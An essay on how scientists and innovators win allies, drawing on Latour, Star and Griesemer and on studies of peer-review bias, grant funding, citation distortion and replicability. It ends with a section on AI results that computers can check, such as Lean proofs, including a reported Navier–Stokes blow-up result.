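The kits could produce light, so they passed the engineers' test, but they failed the villagers' test because a lamp that nobody nearby can install or repair is soon useless. This is the case in which listening to people would most clearly have saved a machine. The manufacturers needed to learn from the villagers and electricians more than they needed to persuade them, since a longer wire would have helped more than a better sales talk.

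Users can also improve a technology themselves. In the late 1970s the aircraft maker McDonnell led in software for computer-aided design and kept its programs to itself. Lockheed sold its own programs to more than 200 users, who improved them quickly, and Lockheed caught up within two years.

It is harder to say how long a sponsor should keep paying. Engineers promoted continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, as a way to cut investment in plant by 25 to 40 per cent. In the United States it took more than fifteen years to become profitable, because mills had to fit it in beside equipment they were still paying for. Workers, foremen and engineers adapted it to each site, and firms kept adopting it even though their own calculations did not justify it.

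The British makers of Porvair, an artificial leather, also persisted. They planned its launch for 1972, when they expected leather to be scarce and demand high, and the price of leather did double. Then rising oil prices made cattle feed expensive, and farmers slaughtered their herds, which made leather cheap again. Fashion also turned to open shoes, in which a foot can breathe whatever the material. The firm kept investing for several years before it closed the factory. Porvair worked as promised, and its makers had asked shoe buyers what they wanted. Better relations with shoe manufacturers might have kept a few of them as customers, but recruiting more allies would not have lowered the price of oil.

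Akrich and colleagues emphasize above all the choice of spokespersons, the few people and instruments an innovator relies on to predict what everyone and everything else will do. Their model is Thomas Edison, who told the press that electricity would replace gas before he had a light bulb to sell. He then staffed Menlo Park, his New Jersey laboratory, with a mathematical physicist, a chemist, mechanics, and a lawyer who dealt with bankers, and stocked it with a library of technical journals.

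Together they could turn a commercial aim into a research problem. Edison calculated that copper wire would make electric light too expensive unless the wires were thin. A thin wire wastes more power as heat, and the waste grows with the square of the current (I²r, where r is the resistance of the wire). A lamp that uses power P and has resistance R draws a current of √(P/R), so a 100-watt lamp draws 10 amperes if its resistance is 1 ohm, but only 1 ampere if its resistance is 100 ohms. With the smaller current, the same wire wastes a hundredth as much power, or a wire with a hundredth of the cross-section wastes the same amount. So Edison's team looked for a filament of high resistance, and found one after much trial and error.

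The bankers and journalists at Menlo Park gave Edison time and money, while the price of copper and the laws of electricity determined what he built. Akrich and colleagues call both the lawyer and the physicist spokespersons, though neither a copper wire nor a scallop larva can be persuaded by argument.

Choosing spokespersons is risky because they have interests of their own. The Paris researchers studied a new burner for powdered coal that kept breaking down. The firm that installed it blamed the coal, the customers and the grinding machine. The designers had heard that this firm was in financial trouble and hoped their company would buy it, which would give the firm a reason not to blame their burner. Akrich and colleagues say that an innovator learns only afterwards which spokespersons deserved to be believed. If so, advising innovators to choose good ones is not much help, but the claim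 understates what people can find out in advance. Watson had grounds for believing Donohue over the textbooks, since Donohue had spent years on the structures of small organic molecules. At Apple, nobody believed an engineer named Smith when he claimed that the Macintosh did not need a separate controller for its mouse, but he came back a few days later with a working prototype.

### People without a voice

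The American political theorist Langdon Winner attacked this line of research in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993). He objected that its practitioners explained in detail how a technology came about but lost interest in what it then did to people's lives. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant, since researchers who follow the participants in a dispute may miss groups that had no voice or were kept out. He complained that a scholar who gives every interpretation equal standing has no basis for saying that one design is better or more just than another.

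Winner had described such a case in 1980. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester and tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machine suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. By the standards of the Paris advice, the harvester was a good innovation. It worked, growers adopted it, and its makers even redesigned the tomato to fit. Nobody needed the pickers' support, so a history of how the machine gained its allies could leave them out.

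Pinch and Bijker did include women who could not ride the high-wheeler, and even people who hated cyclists, so their method does not have to ignore outsiders. Bijker argued in 1993 that the field had taken an academic detour and could now return to politics better armed. If a machine could have turned out differently, its critics need not accept it as inevitable. This is a fair answer to the charge that the method is useless, but critics still have to say what was wrong with a design, and they cannot get that reason from interpretative flexibility. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, accepted more of the criticism and used ideas from political economy and the study of organisations to explain why some groups get to shape a design and others do not.

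In 1996 Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline replied with the case of the car in rural America. Farmers at first hated the car because it frightened their horses and tore up their roads. Later they bought Model Ts and used the engines to run washing machines and grind feed, which Ford had not planned. Some manufacturers warned against this, and others sold conversion kits. Kline and Pinch showed that users can reinterpret a machine long after its designers think it is finished. But the farmers could do this because they owned their cars, whereas the tomato pickers did not own the harvester.

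## Who does the recruiting

At Menlo Park a lawyer dealt with Edison's bankers, so the chemist was free to work on filaments. Latour examines this division of labour in the fourth chapter of *Science in Action*. He imagines two observers who spend the same week with two members of a California laboratory. One follows the head of the laboratory, whom Latour calls the boss, and the other follows a woman who works for him. Latour says in a note that the details are accurate but the boss is a type rather than a real person, so the observers' diaries illustrate how a laboratory can work but not how often laboratories work that way.

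### The boss and the collaborator

The laboratory studies a brain substance that Latour calls pandorin. The boss spends the first day at the bench and the second on the phone to twelve colleagues in four countries. He then flies to Aberdeen to meet a scientist who denies that pandorin is a separate substance with any role in the body. He discusses patents and clinical trials with a drug company in the south of France, and plans a new laboratory with the Ministry of Health in Paris. A scientist from Stockholm shows him a prototype instrument that can find traces of pandorin in rat brains. The boss promises to advertise it and gives the man samples to test.

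In Washington he tells the President that research will soon break through and that it needs more money. He asks the National Academy of Sciences for a new sub-section, and he complains to the board of the journal *Endocrinology* that its referees don't understand his field. Back in California he teaches a course, receives the visitors inspecting a million-dollar grant, and asks psychiatrists to try pandorin on patients with schizophrenia. He also visits a slaughterhouse to ask for a way to cut off sheep's heads without damaging the hypothalamus.

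His collaborator spends the week testing pandorin, twelve hours a day. Her few phone calls are with the boss, suppliers and people doing the same work elsewhere. She is a little condescending about his trip and wants to keep away from lawyers, industry and government. "I am just doing science," she says.

When the observers compare notes after a year, they find that much of what the researcher relies on came from the boss's travels. *Endocrinology* has accepted her paper for a new section that he created. A diabetes association began paying for her new technician after his speech in Washington. The slaughterhouse sends cleaner hypothalami, and two students have come to her from his course. She also has the Swedish instrument, and the French ministry has offered her a laboratory of her own.

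The boss needs her just as much, because he has nothing to offer a ministry or a drug company unless her tests keep coming out well. He also promises a great deal. In Paris he tells journalists to expect a revolution in brain research, and then attacks journalists for chasing sensational discoveries. On the plane home he corrects an article he has written saying that pandorin probably caused the mystical experiences of Saint John of the Cross. Three days earlier he was in Aberdeen with a man who did not think pandorin was a distinct substance. Latour points out that this overselling puts pressure on the laboratory work, since the data have to hold up when somebody challenges the boss's claims.

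Most of the boss's errands could not affect whether he was right about pandorin. The President could pay for more tests but not change their results. The trip to Aberdeen and the samples for the Swedish scientist were different because they put the claim in front of people who might find it wrong, and for that the boss needed pure samples more than charm.

Latour takes his second example, a real one, from Tracy Kidder's 1981 book about the Data General team that built the Eclipse MV/8000, the computer John Whittaker used to display the double helix. The company had moved its research to North Carolina, and its president, Edson de Castro, had told Tom West not to start a new project in Massachusetts. For a while, West pretended he wasn't building a computer. Later he was always away at headquarters, marketing firms and trade fairs, while his young engineers wrote the machine's lowest-level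 instructions and grumbled about his politicking.

West was a salesman, but he also understood the hardware. One night a friend let him into a basement that housed a VAX, the rival computer made by DEC. He pulled out its circuit boards, saw how complicated and expensive it was, and decided that his own machine could still compete. He also insisted that the new computer run customers' existing software, though he lost some of his best engineers, who wanted to design something neater. Without his knowledge of circuit boards, he would have had trouble knowing which promises his team could keep.

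Latour concludes from these cases that work inside a laboratory and recruitment outside it increase each other. At first the boss takes whatever funds he can get and tinkers with the instruments he has. As results come in, he joins the committees that distribute the money and advises the firms that make the instruments. This brings in more staff and equipment, which produce more results. Latour thinks visitors to a giant particle accelerator are mistaken if they see physicists cut off from everyone's practical concerns. The physicists can think about nothing but physics because other people have tied their work to the interests of millions.

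Watson and Crick, for example, worked in a laboratory that Bragg had raised the money for. In 1947 he persuaded Britain's Medical Research Council to fund a small unit at the Cavendish, where Max Perutz and John Kendrew would study the structure of proteins. Crick joined it in 1949 and Watson in 1951. Bragg's persuasion made their discovery of the structure of DNA possible, though he had wanted the money for research on proteins and had told them to leave DNA alone.

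The enterprise therefore needs recruiting, but not every skilled member has to do it. The collaborator, or an AI system in her place, could be hopeless at winning people over and still do excellent work, as long as a colleague did the travelling. According to American figures from the early 1980s in Latour's notes, about 355,000 scientists and engineers worked in research, 515,000 in development, and 224,000 in managing the two, so about one in five was a manager. This is only a loose guide to who did the recruiting, since many managers never meet a minister and many researchers write their own grant applications.

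A laboratory also has to be large enough to divide the labour. In a laboratory of one or two people, whoever does the experiments has to find the money too.

### The chip designer nobody needed

João Dellacruz, another of Latour's composite characters, designs electronic chips in São Paulo. When he started, the military government, industry and the university all wanted Brazil to build its own computers. João and his boss argued that the country should make its own chips too. But the government limited imports of computers, not chips, and foreign chips were cheaper and better than any João could design.

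João won a fellowship to study in Belgium, but when he came home his instruments were too poor to show the circuits he had worked on there. His supervisor left for a job in Belgium. A state committee refused to pay for new equipment because the field had too few researchers to justify it. With inflation at 300 per cent, he was considering a third part-time job, and he had not written a page of his thesis.

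According to Latour, João was also losing his skill. Nobody read his drafts, tried to break his designs or helped debug his prototypes, and he could no longer tell which of his ideas were sound. Latour concludes that an isolated specialist is "a contradiction in terms".

This is too strong. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. But he had a professor's salary at Princeton, and he eventually needed other people. After he announced his proof in 1993, a colleague checking it found a gap, which Wiles closed the next year with help from his former student Richard Taylor. João had neither such a salary nor such critics. Critics do not have to be won over, and are most useful while they remain unconvinced, but they have to be interested enough to read the work.

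A better recruiter in João's place might have persuaded the government to limit chip imports too. Brazilian firms would then have had to buy his chips, even though Japanese chips were by then a hundred times more powerful. Protection would have improved his chips only if he had used the time and money to buy instruments and hire colleagues.

### Napoleon at Borodino

Even a gifted recruiter's skill is only part of the reason an enterprise succeeds. Latour makes this point with a comparison from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. Historians write that Napoleon led his army through Russia and won the battle of Borodino in 1812, though he could not see most of the battle from his hill. Around him half a million people by Latour's count (most estimates are about half that) were confusing orders, ignoring them, running away or dying bravely. Afterwards everyone from his own soldiers to the Tsar held Napoleon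 responsible for the victory, which later turned out to be a defeat. Latour says nobody can sum up the battle as Napoleon having the power and the others obeying. He thinks the same is true of a few famous scientists and the millions of people who take up their work.

Tolstoy went further and argued that Napoleon's orders made almost no difference. Latour's argument does not depend on this claim, which is hard to accept. Napoleon refused to send his Imperial Guard into the battle, and historians still argue about whether the Guard would have destroyed the Russian army. West's choices mattered too. But the comparison is a good reason not to judge a founder's persuasiveness by the size of what followed, because when many people contribute and one gets the credit, he will look more persuasive than he was.

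Sometimes the person who gets the credit did not recruit the others. In the 1860s the British surgeon Joseph Lister had patients dying of infection and went looking for help. He read Pasteur's work on fermentation, suspected that wounds became infected in a similar way, and spent years developing dressings that killed the germs. In his lectures he credited the original idea to Pasteur, who had never made it usable in surgery. Latour uses the case to show how people argue over credit, but it also shows that a published result can gain an important ally without its author recruiting anyone.

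### Working together without agreeing

Lister at least shared Pasteur's view of germs. The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer describe people who worked together for decades with quite different ideas of what they were doing. Their paper, *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), is about the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley.

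Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 to record California's animals before they disappeared. She paid the staff, approved the budget in detail and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. She chose Joseph Grinnell as director, and he wanted to show how changes in the environment drive evolution. The amateur collectors liked camping and cared about conservation. The university wanted funds and prestige. Trappers wanted cash, or animals they could eat in exchange for ones only zoologists wanted.

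Grinnell gave collectors strict rules for preserving and labelling an animal, and had them record where and when they caught it. He did not try to convert these people to his theory. Star and Griesemer point out that such rules standardise how people work but not their reasons for doing it, so an amateur could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory. According to Latour, the geologist Charles Lyell had a similar problem a century earlier. He needed amateurs to gather rocks and fossils, but he did not want them meddling in debates about the age of the earth.

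Star and Griesemer use the term "boundary objects" for things that several groups share in this way. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use for its own purposes, but definite enough for all of them to recognise. The museum's collection was one, since anyone could take what they needed from it. So was the idea of a species, a simplified description that matches no single animal exactly. California itself was another, since the collectors and biologists used maps with the same outline, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed zones of plant and animal life. The last kind was the standard form that collectors filled in.

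Boundary objects reduce the need for persuasion but do not remove it. Alexander complained that a trapper called Knowles kept hitting animals on the head and breaking their skulls, and that men like him resented the extra care she demanded in skinning. She kept paying him because she hoped he would get her a panther. Grinnell also had to keep Alexander's support, so he chose research questions that suited the region she wanted to document. But she had hired him, and one could just as easily tell the story with her as the recruiter and him as the ally. Star and Griesemer make this a general criticism of Callon and Latour, whose stories usually have a single obligatory passage point and follow the person who controls it, whereas at Berkeley several people were recruiting one another at once.

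The records were also useful to people Grinnell could never have met. In the 2000s, biologists from the museum returned to places he had surveyed in Yosemite. Craig Moritz and colleagues reported in 2008 that half of the 28 small mammal species they studied had shifted the limits of their range uphill, by about 500 metres on average. Grinnell did not have to persuade these biologists, because he had made sure they could use his notes.

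The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied a similar problem in cancer research, asking in a 1987 article what makes a research problem "do-able". She answered that three levels of work have to fit together: the experiment, the laboratory with its staff and equipment, and the wider world of funders, colleagues and suppliers. João's problem was do-able in Belgium but stopped being do-able in São Paulo. Making the levels fit includes persuading a funding agency, but much of it is buying supplies, finding people with the right skills and reorganising the work when something goes wrong.

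The next year Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, explained how one approach became do-able in many laboratories at once. Scientists can win people over by fitting their work to each group's aims, the easiest of Latour's five translations, but doing this separately for every group takes a lot of work. Molecular biologists instead offered every group the same package, which combined the theory that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes, with standard methods for copying, reading and transferring DNA. A laboratory could use the methods to test the theory on the kind of cancer it already studied. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects in 1983, for $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, for $103.2 million. Some of this growth may be relabelling, because the agency had no category for oncogenes before 1983.

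Fujimura thinks the package needed people to spread it. Laboratories had to learn new skills and buy new equipment, and she writes that changing how people work takes a lot of convincing. The package made it easier to convince each additional laboratory. By 1984, in her account, researchers were joining mainly because so many others had, while *Science* was still describing the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancer as circumstantial. Popularity is a weak reason to believe a theory, but this one has held up well. Doctors now treat some leukaemias and breast cancers with drugs that block the products of particular oncogenes.

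### The people the story leaves out

Star took her criticism further in "On being allergic to onions", an essay in *A Sociology of Monsters* (ed. Law, 1991). She compares Latour's Pasteur to an executive who puts on a hard hat for the factory floor and talks statistics in the boardroom. Pasteur offers farmers healing, statisticians a way to explain their data, and public health workers a theory of disease. His power depends on allies who do much of the work and then attribute the results to him. One of them was Charles Chamberland, whose vaccine protected the sheep in Pasteur's public trial.

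Star also objects that stories like this overlook the people a successful network does not suit. For example, she is allergic to onions, and when she ordered a hamburger without them at a restaurant, she waited far longer than her friends did for theirs. She eventually learned to order the standard burger and scrape the onions off. The restaurant runs smoothly partly because customers like her do this extra work, which nobody counts.

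Star does not deny that somebody has to bring in the money, so her objection does not refute Latour's loop. But it limits what his cases can show about persuasion. A historian who follows the recruiter sees persuasion everywhere, because the recruiter spends his day persuading people. Technicians, trappers and clerks may have joined for a wage, or because their employer told them to. Grinnell wrote that museums should not casually leave the labelling of specimens to a "'25-cent-an-hour' girl", so presumably some museums did, and nobody had to persuade such a clerk of a theory of evolution. Star and Griesemer admit that their study has a "managerial bias", because the university archives kept the letters of the director and the patron, while the records of the collectors are scattered.

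Latour's fifth rule of method tells researchers to list everyone who does the work, however long the list gets, but an observer who follows the boss meets these people only when the boss does. Latour's observer went with the boss to the slaughterhouse and was too nauseated to hear what he said to the head of the crew. The hypothalami were cleaner afterwards, so the crew must have changed how they worked. The observer's diary does not show whether the boss persuaded them, paid them, or got their foreman to give an order.

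## What measurements show about support and correctness

Case histories rarely show how much support mattered, because work with many supporters tends to have good evidence too. The double helix, for example, was right, and Bragg, Wilkins, Franklin and Pauling all accepted it. Researchers can separate the two by giving identical work different amounts of support and comparing how it fares, or by checking whether widely supported claims are right more often than others. Most of the measurements compare how work or people fare with more or less support, so they show a good deal about uptake but don't establish whether the work was correct.

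### One manuscript under different names

In 1968 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested whether an author's prominence affects peer review, using a real finance paper by two authors at Chapman University. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. The editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all. The team had kept the paper off the internet so that nobody could look up who wrote it.

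In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so reviewers saw a name, if any, only after they had agreed to review. These reviewers submitted 313 reports. Among those who saw Inoua's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw Smith's.

Suppose an editor asks two independent reviewers and rejects the paper if either recommends rejection. Under Smith's name, the paper passes with a probability of 0.774 × 0.774, or 60 per cent. With no name it passes 27 per cent of the time, and under Inoua's name 12 per cent. The text is the same each time, so under this rule the laureate's name makes the paper five times as likely to pass as the novice's. Passing matters because this journal eventually published 93 per cent of the papers it sent back for revision between 2018 and 2020.

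A reviewer could defend some of this. A laureate's papers are probably better than average, so his name is evidence about things a reviewer can't check, such as how carefully he handled the data. But Smith's name also raised the ratings for things reviewers could check, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Smith and his coauthor both wrote the paper, so reviewers who inferred its quality from its author came to opposite conclusions depending on which name they saw.

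The penalty for being unknown may be smaller at an ordinary journal. When the invitation named Inoua, the researchers who agreed to review were milder, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those on the anonymous paper. Smith kept his advantage. Of the researchers who replied, 39 per cent accepted an invitation naming Smith, compared with 31 per cent for an anonymous one.

The experiment used one paper at one finance journal, and the reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study of peer review, but not how the study was designed. A more basic limit is that nobody knows whether the paper deserved publication, so we can't tell whether Inoua's reviewers were too harsh or Smith's were too kind.

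A smaller trial in surgery came closer to testing whether reviewers can tell good work from bad. According to The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016), Kanu Okike and colleagues fabricated a manuscript, put the names of two prestigious surgeons on it, and sent it to reviewers through the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. They received 119 reviews and reported in *JAMA* that 87 per cent of the reviewers who could see the names recommended acceptance, against 68 per cent of those who could not. They had also planted five small errors in the manuscript, and both groups missed nearly all of them.

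The pattern also appears outside experiments. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers to a conference are underrepresented where reviewers can see authors' names. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because conferences that hide names may differ from the others in ways the comparison did not account for.

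### Grants that lead to grants

Latour's boss used results to get money and money to get results. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found that, in the Netherlands, part of that loop can run without any better results. It studied the Veni, a grant of up to €250,000 that the main Dutch programme for young scientists offers to people who have recently finished a doctorate. Committees rank the applicants and fund everyone above a strict cut-off. Applicants just above the line are almost as good as those just below it, so if their careers then diverge, the grant is the most likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

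Of the narrow winners, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. After eight years, not counting the first grant, the winners had received more than twice as much funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000 on average. They were also more likely to have become full professors. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in publications, citations or the h-index, a measure that combines the two. Measurable gains in productivity or influence from the first grant therefore do not explain the winners' extra funding, though the grant may have given them time to write better proposals.

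Reviewers' preference for past winners explains only part of the gap, because many of the losers stopped applying. Among the narrow winners, 59 per cent applied for a mid-career grant and 26 per cent won one, so 44 per cent of applicants succeeded. Among the narrow losers, 40 per cent applied and 10 per cent won, so 25 per cent of applicants succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25 per cent success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a grant, which would have closed 5 of the 16 points between the groups. If they had applied no more often but had the winners' success rate, about 18 per cent would have won, which leaves 8 points for the difference in applying. So between about 30 and 50 per cent of the gap comes from losers who did not apply. The rest is not necessarily favouritism, since the losers who applied again may have differed in ability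 from the winners who did.

Bol and colleagues also estimated how much of the funding gap between applicants came from the first grant. Over eight years, the best-ranked applicants received about €450,000 more than the worst-ranked. Applicants on either side of the funding line were separated by €180,000, or 40 per cent of that gap. Differences in the applicants' promise, as the committees judged it, could account for at most the other 60 per cent.

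The effect looks smaller in other countries. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada, Luxembourg, Austria and Britain. Of the applicants who won an early grant, 26 per cent won a later one, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not. Among applicants near the funding line, the gap was about 3 points instead of 11. So roughly a quarter of the advantage came from having won, and the rest from other differences between the applicants. The 3-point estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 1,699 people, and Traag and colleagues put the chance that there was no advantage at about 9 per cent.

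Like Bol and colleagues, Traag and colleagues found that people who had won a grant were more likely to apply again. They estimated that an average applicant had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years after a success and a 29 per cent chance after a failure. They did not find that reviewers reliably gave higher scores to people who already had a grant. The comparison is limited because most of these funders have no strict cut-off, so the team had to estimate one, and because the team could not see whether rejected applicants had gone to a different funder. The journal *eLife* has published the work with reviews, but the team had not revised it in response.

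*Early-career setback and future career impact*, by Wang and colleagues, reported that people who narrowly missed an early grant and later applied again wrote papers with more citations than people who narrowly won. This seemed to mean that failure had made them stronger. Traag and colleagues re-examined the finding and saw the same pattern, but they think it comes from who applied again. If rejected scientists return only when their work has gone well, while successful ones return anyway, the rejected scientists who return will look better even if rejection taught them nothing. A historian who writes only about inventors who persisted can also wrongly credit early failure for their later success.

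*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, fits the Dutch result. Early grants led to more research income later, and the only other gains were among women, whose work was cited more and had more influence. All these researchers measured outcomes by money and citations, which are both forms of uptake. A scientist could do well on all these measures with results that nobody else can reproduce.

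### How a claim can gather citations

Schally cited 35 papers to defend his hormone. The neurologist Steven Greenberg traced through citations how a specialty came to believe a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease in which muscles waste away. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), he collected every English-language paper in the PubMed database that addressed this claim, and found 242 papers with 675 relevant citations between them.

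Only ten of the papers had experimental data on whether the protein and its precursors were abnormally present in these patients' muscles. Four supported the claim that they were, all from the same laboratory. The other six weakened or contradicted it, including two from that laboratory. Three of the six were by independent groups, which examined 35 patients in total. They saw no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

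Later authors cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94 per cent of the citations went to the four supportive ones, or about 50 for each supportive paper and 2 for each critical one. Unequal citation can be fair, because better experiments deserve more attention, but Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the four supportive papers. For example, they did not count how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not properly tell beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Later authors rarely cited the six critical papers, even though nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

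Greenberg traced chains of citation, in which one paper cites a second that cites a third, and found that 95 per cent of the supporting chains ran through four review articles by a single research group. There were 220,553 supporting chains and 28 critical ones. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because chains multiply quickly wherever papers cite one another. Direct citations are a fairer guide, and 636 of those were supportive and 21 critical.

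Some authors also changed the meaning of the work they cited. One team had found none of the protein in three of its five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited this result as confirmation. In another case, researchers had suggested that beta amyloid builds up before the other damage appears, and later papers stated this as fact and cited the suggestion as evidence. Latour and Woolgar described a fact as a statement whose qualifications colleagues have dropped, and here colleagues dropped them without a new experiment.

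Greenberg then obtained nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health that mentioned the claim. Eight contained the same kinds of slanted or unfounded citations, and some used these citations to argue for funding. To test the effect of the slant, he altered his network so that every paper making the claim also cited the equivalent critical evidence available at the time. He scored the papers with a method like the one search engines use to rank web pages. Five of the six neglected papers now ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones.

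Greenberg's case is good evidence that uptake of a claim can grow for a decade with hardly any new data, but one claim can't show how often this happens. The claim was in his own specialty, and he had to judge from the wording whether each citation was supportive or critical. A colleague checked only 17 per cent of the papers. Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle, so he could not say that the claim was false, and authors may cite just as carelessly in favour of true claims.

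### When a leading scientist dies

In Greenberg's network, a single group wrote the papers and reviews that everybody else relied on. Economists have studied what happens to a field when a leading scientist suddenly dies. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" in 2019, alluding to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leaders had lived.

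After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. In a 2015 version of the paper, the increase averaged 8 per cent. The newcomers built on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to block rivals through journals or grant committees. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field.

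An untimely death has little to do with whether the star's ideas were right, so the comparison is a fair test of whether a star's presence affects who enters a field. The comparison doesn't show that the star was wrong or the newcomers right, because a highly cited paper can be mistaken. The increase is also modest given that the field lost its most important person, so most of what outsiders do there must depend on other things.

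### Do well-supported claims hold up?

Finding out whether support goes with correctness requires a test of the claims that does not depend on their supporters. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used such a test for claims that a drug makes a human gene more or less active. They compared published claims, taken from a database that curators had compiled from the literature, with results from LINCS L1000, an American programme in which robots applied thousands of chemicals to human cells and measured how the genes responded. The two sources had 51,292 claims in common, from 3,363 articles.

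A claim passed if the robots measured a change in the same direction. This test is lenient, since a random claim would pass about half the time. Danchev and colleagues focused on the 21,181 claims for which the robots had measured a consistent effect across different cells, doses and times. In this group, 60 per cent of the claims with little support passed, and nearly all of these had appeared in only one paper each.

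Claims that several papers agreed on passed more often. Danchev and colleagues compared each group's pass rate with the rate expected by chance. It was 19 per cent higher than chance for claims with little support and 45.5 per cent higher for those with the strongest support, which had about seven papers behind them on average. Claims that most papers contradicted did worse than chance. So in this field uptake and correctness go together to some extent, and Greenberg's case does not show that scientific agreement is worthless.

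The claims that won support were already better when they were first reported, so the agreement did not make them true. Danchev and colleagues looked at the first paper to report each claim that later gained strong support, and 72 per cent of these passed.

Some wrong claims pass by luck, which hides part of the difference. Suppose that a correct claim always passes and a wrong one passes half the time. If a share t of the claims is correct, the pass rate is t + (1 − t)/2, so t is twice the pass rate minus one. A pass rate of 60 per cent then means that 20 per cent of the claims were correct, and 72 per cent means 44 per cent. The robots also make mistakes, so both shares are probably too low. By this rough estimate, claims that went on to gain strong support were about twice as likely to be right as those that nobody followed up, though many of them may still have been wrong.

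Another possible reason for the gap is that scientists who test a claim and find nothing often do not publish, so a false claim may stay in a single paper even if several laboratories have tested it. The researchers suspect this. If they are right, some of the correction in biology goes unpublished, and a reader of the journals cannot tell a claim that others tested and dropped from one that nobody else tested. In the study, 89 per cent of all the claims had the support of only one published finding.

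Danchev and colleagues then asked whether it matters who the supporters are. For 2,493 claims supported by several papers, they measured how centralized the supporting community was, meaning how far the same few people had written most of the papers. The odds that a claim would pass were 0.36 times as high for the most centralized community in the sample as for the least. For example, if a claim from the least centralized community had odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, the same claim from the most centralized one would have odds of 1.44 to 1, or 59 per cent. A claim with wide support from a single centralized community was about as likely to pass as a claim supported by a single paper.

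Part of the reason is that people rarely contradict themselves. Two papers on the same claim disagreed about 1 per cent of the time when they shared an author, and about 11 per cent when they came from separate teams. If the robots' results are a fair guide, the lower figure reflects loyalty to a result more than its accuracy. This is why the rival group's sequence was such good support for Guillemin's hormone, while the four reviews in Greenberg's network added nothing to the evidence on beta amyloid, even though counting allies would give them equal weight.

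This is the only one of these studies with an outside check on whether large numbers of published claims were right, but the check covers only the direction of an effect, not its size, for one type of claim in one field. The robots' results are noisy, and Danchev and colleagues set aside more than half of the claims because the robots found no consistent effect. The study was also observational, so centralized groups may have worked on claims that were harder to get right. The difference between centralized and decentralized communities remained after Danchev and colleagues accounted for how much each effect varied between experiments.

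## How far AI results can be settled without persuading people

The robots that measured gene activity in the LINCS programme tested a claim the same way whether one paper supported it or seven. Some AI results can be checked this way too, so their makers can find out whether the results are right without winning anyone's goodwill. How much persuading this saves depends on the field. Mathematics, protein science, materials chemistry and software all have checks, but the checks test different things, and some need many more people than others.

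### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The computer rejects a proof if any step does not follow from the steps before it. The author's name and references don't affect the result, and a critic who distrusts the author can run the check again.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about ninety years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had found a blow-up. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize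 Problem*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the company as saying that the agents took about 88 hours and that the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, took another 17. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the same day that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. Even small conventions can cause a mismatch. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for whole numbers from zero upwards, so a formula may mean something different in code than on paper.

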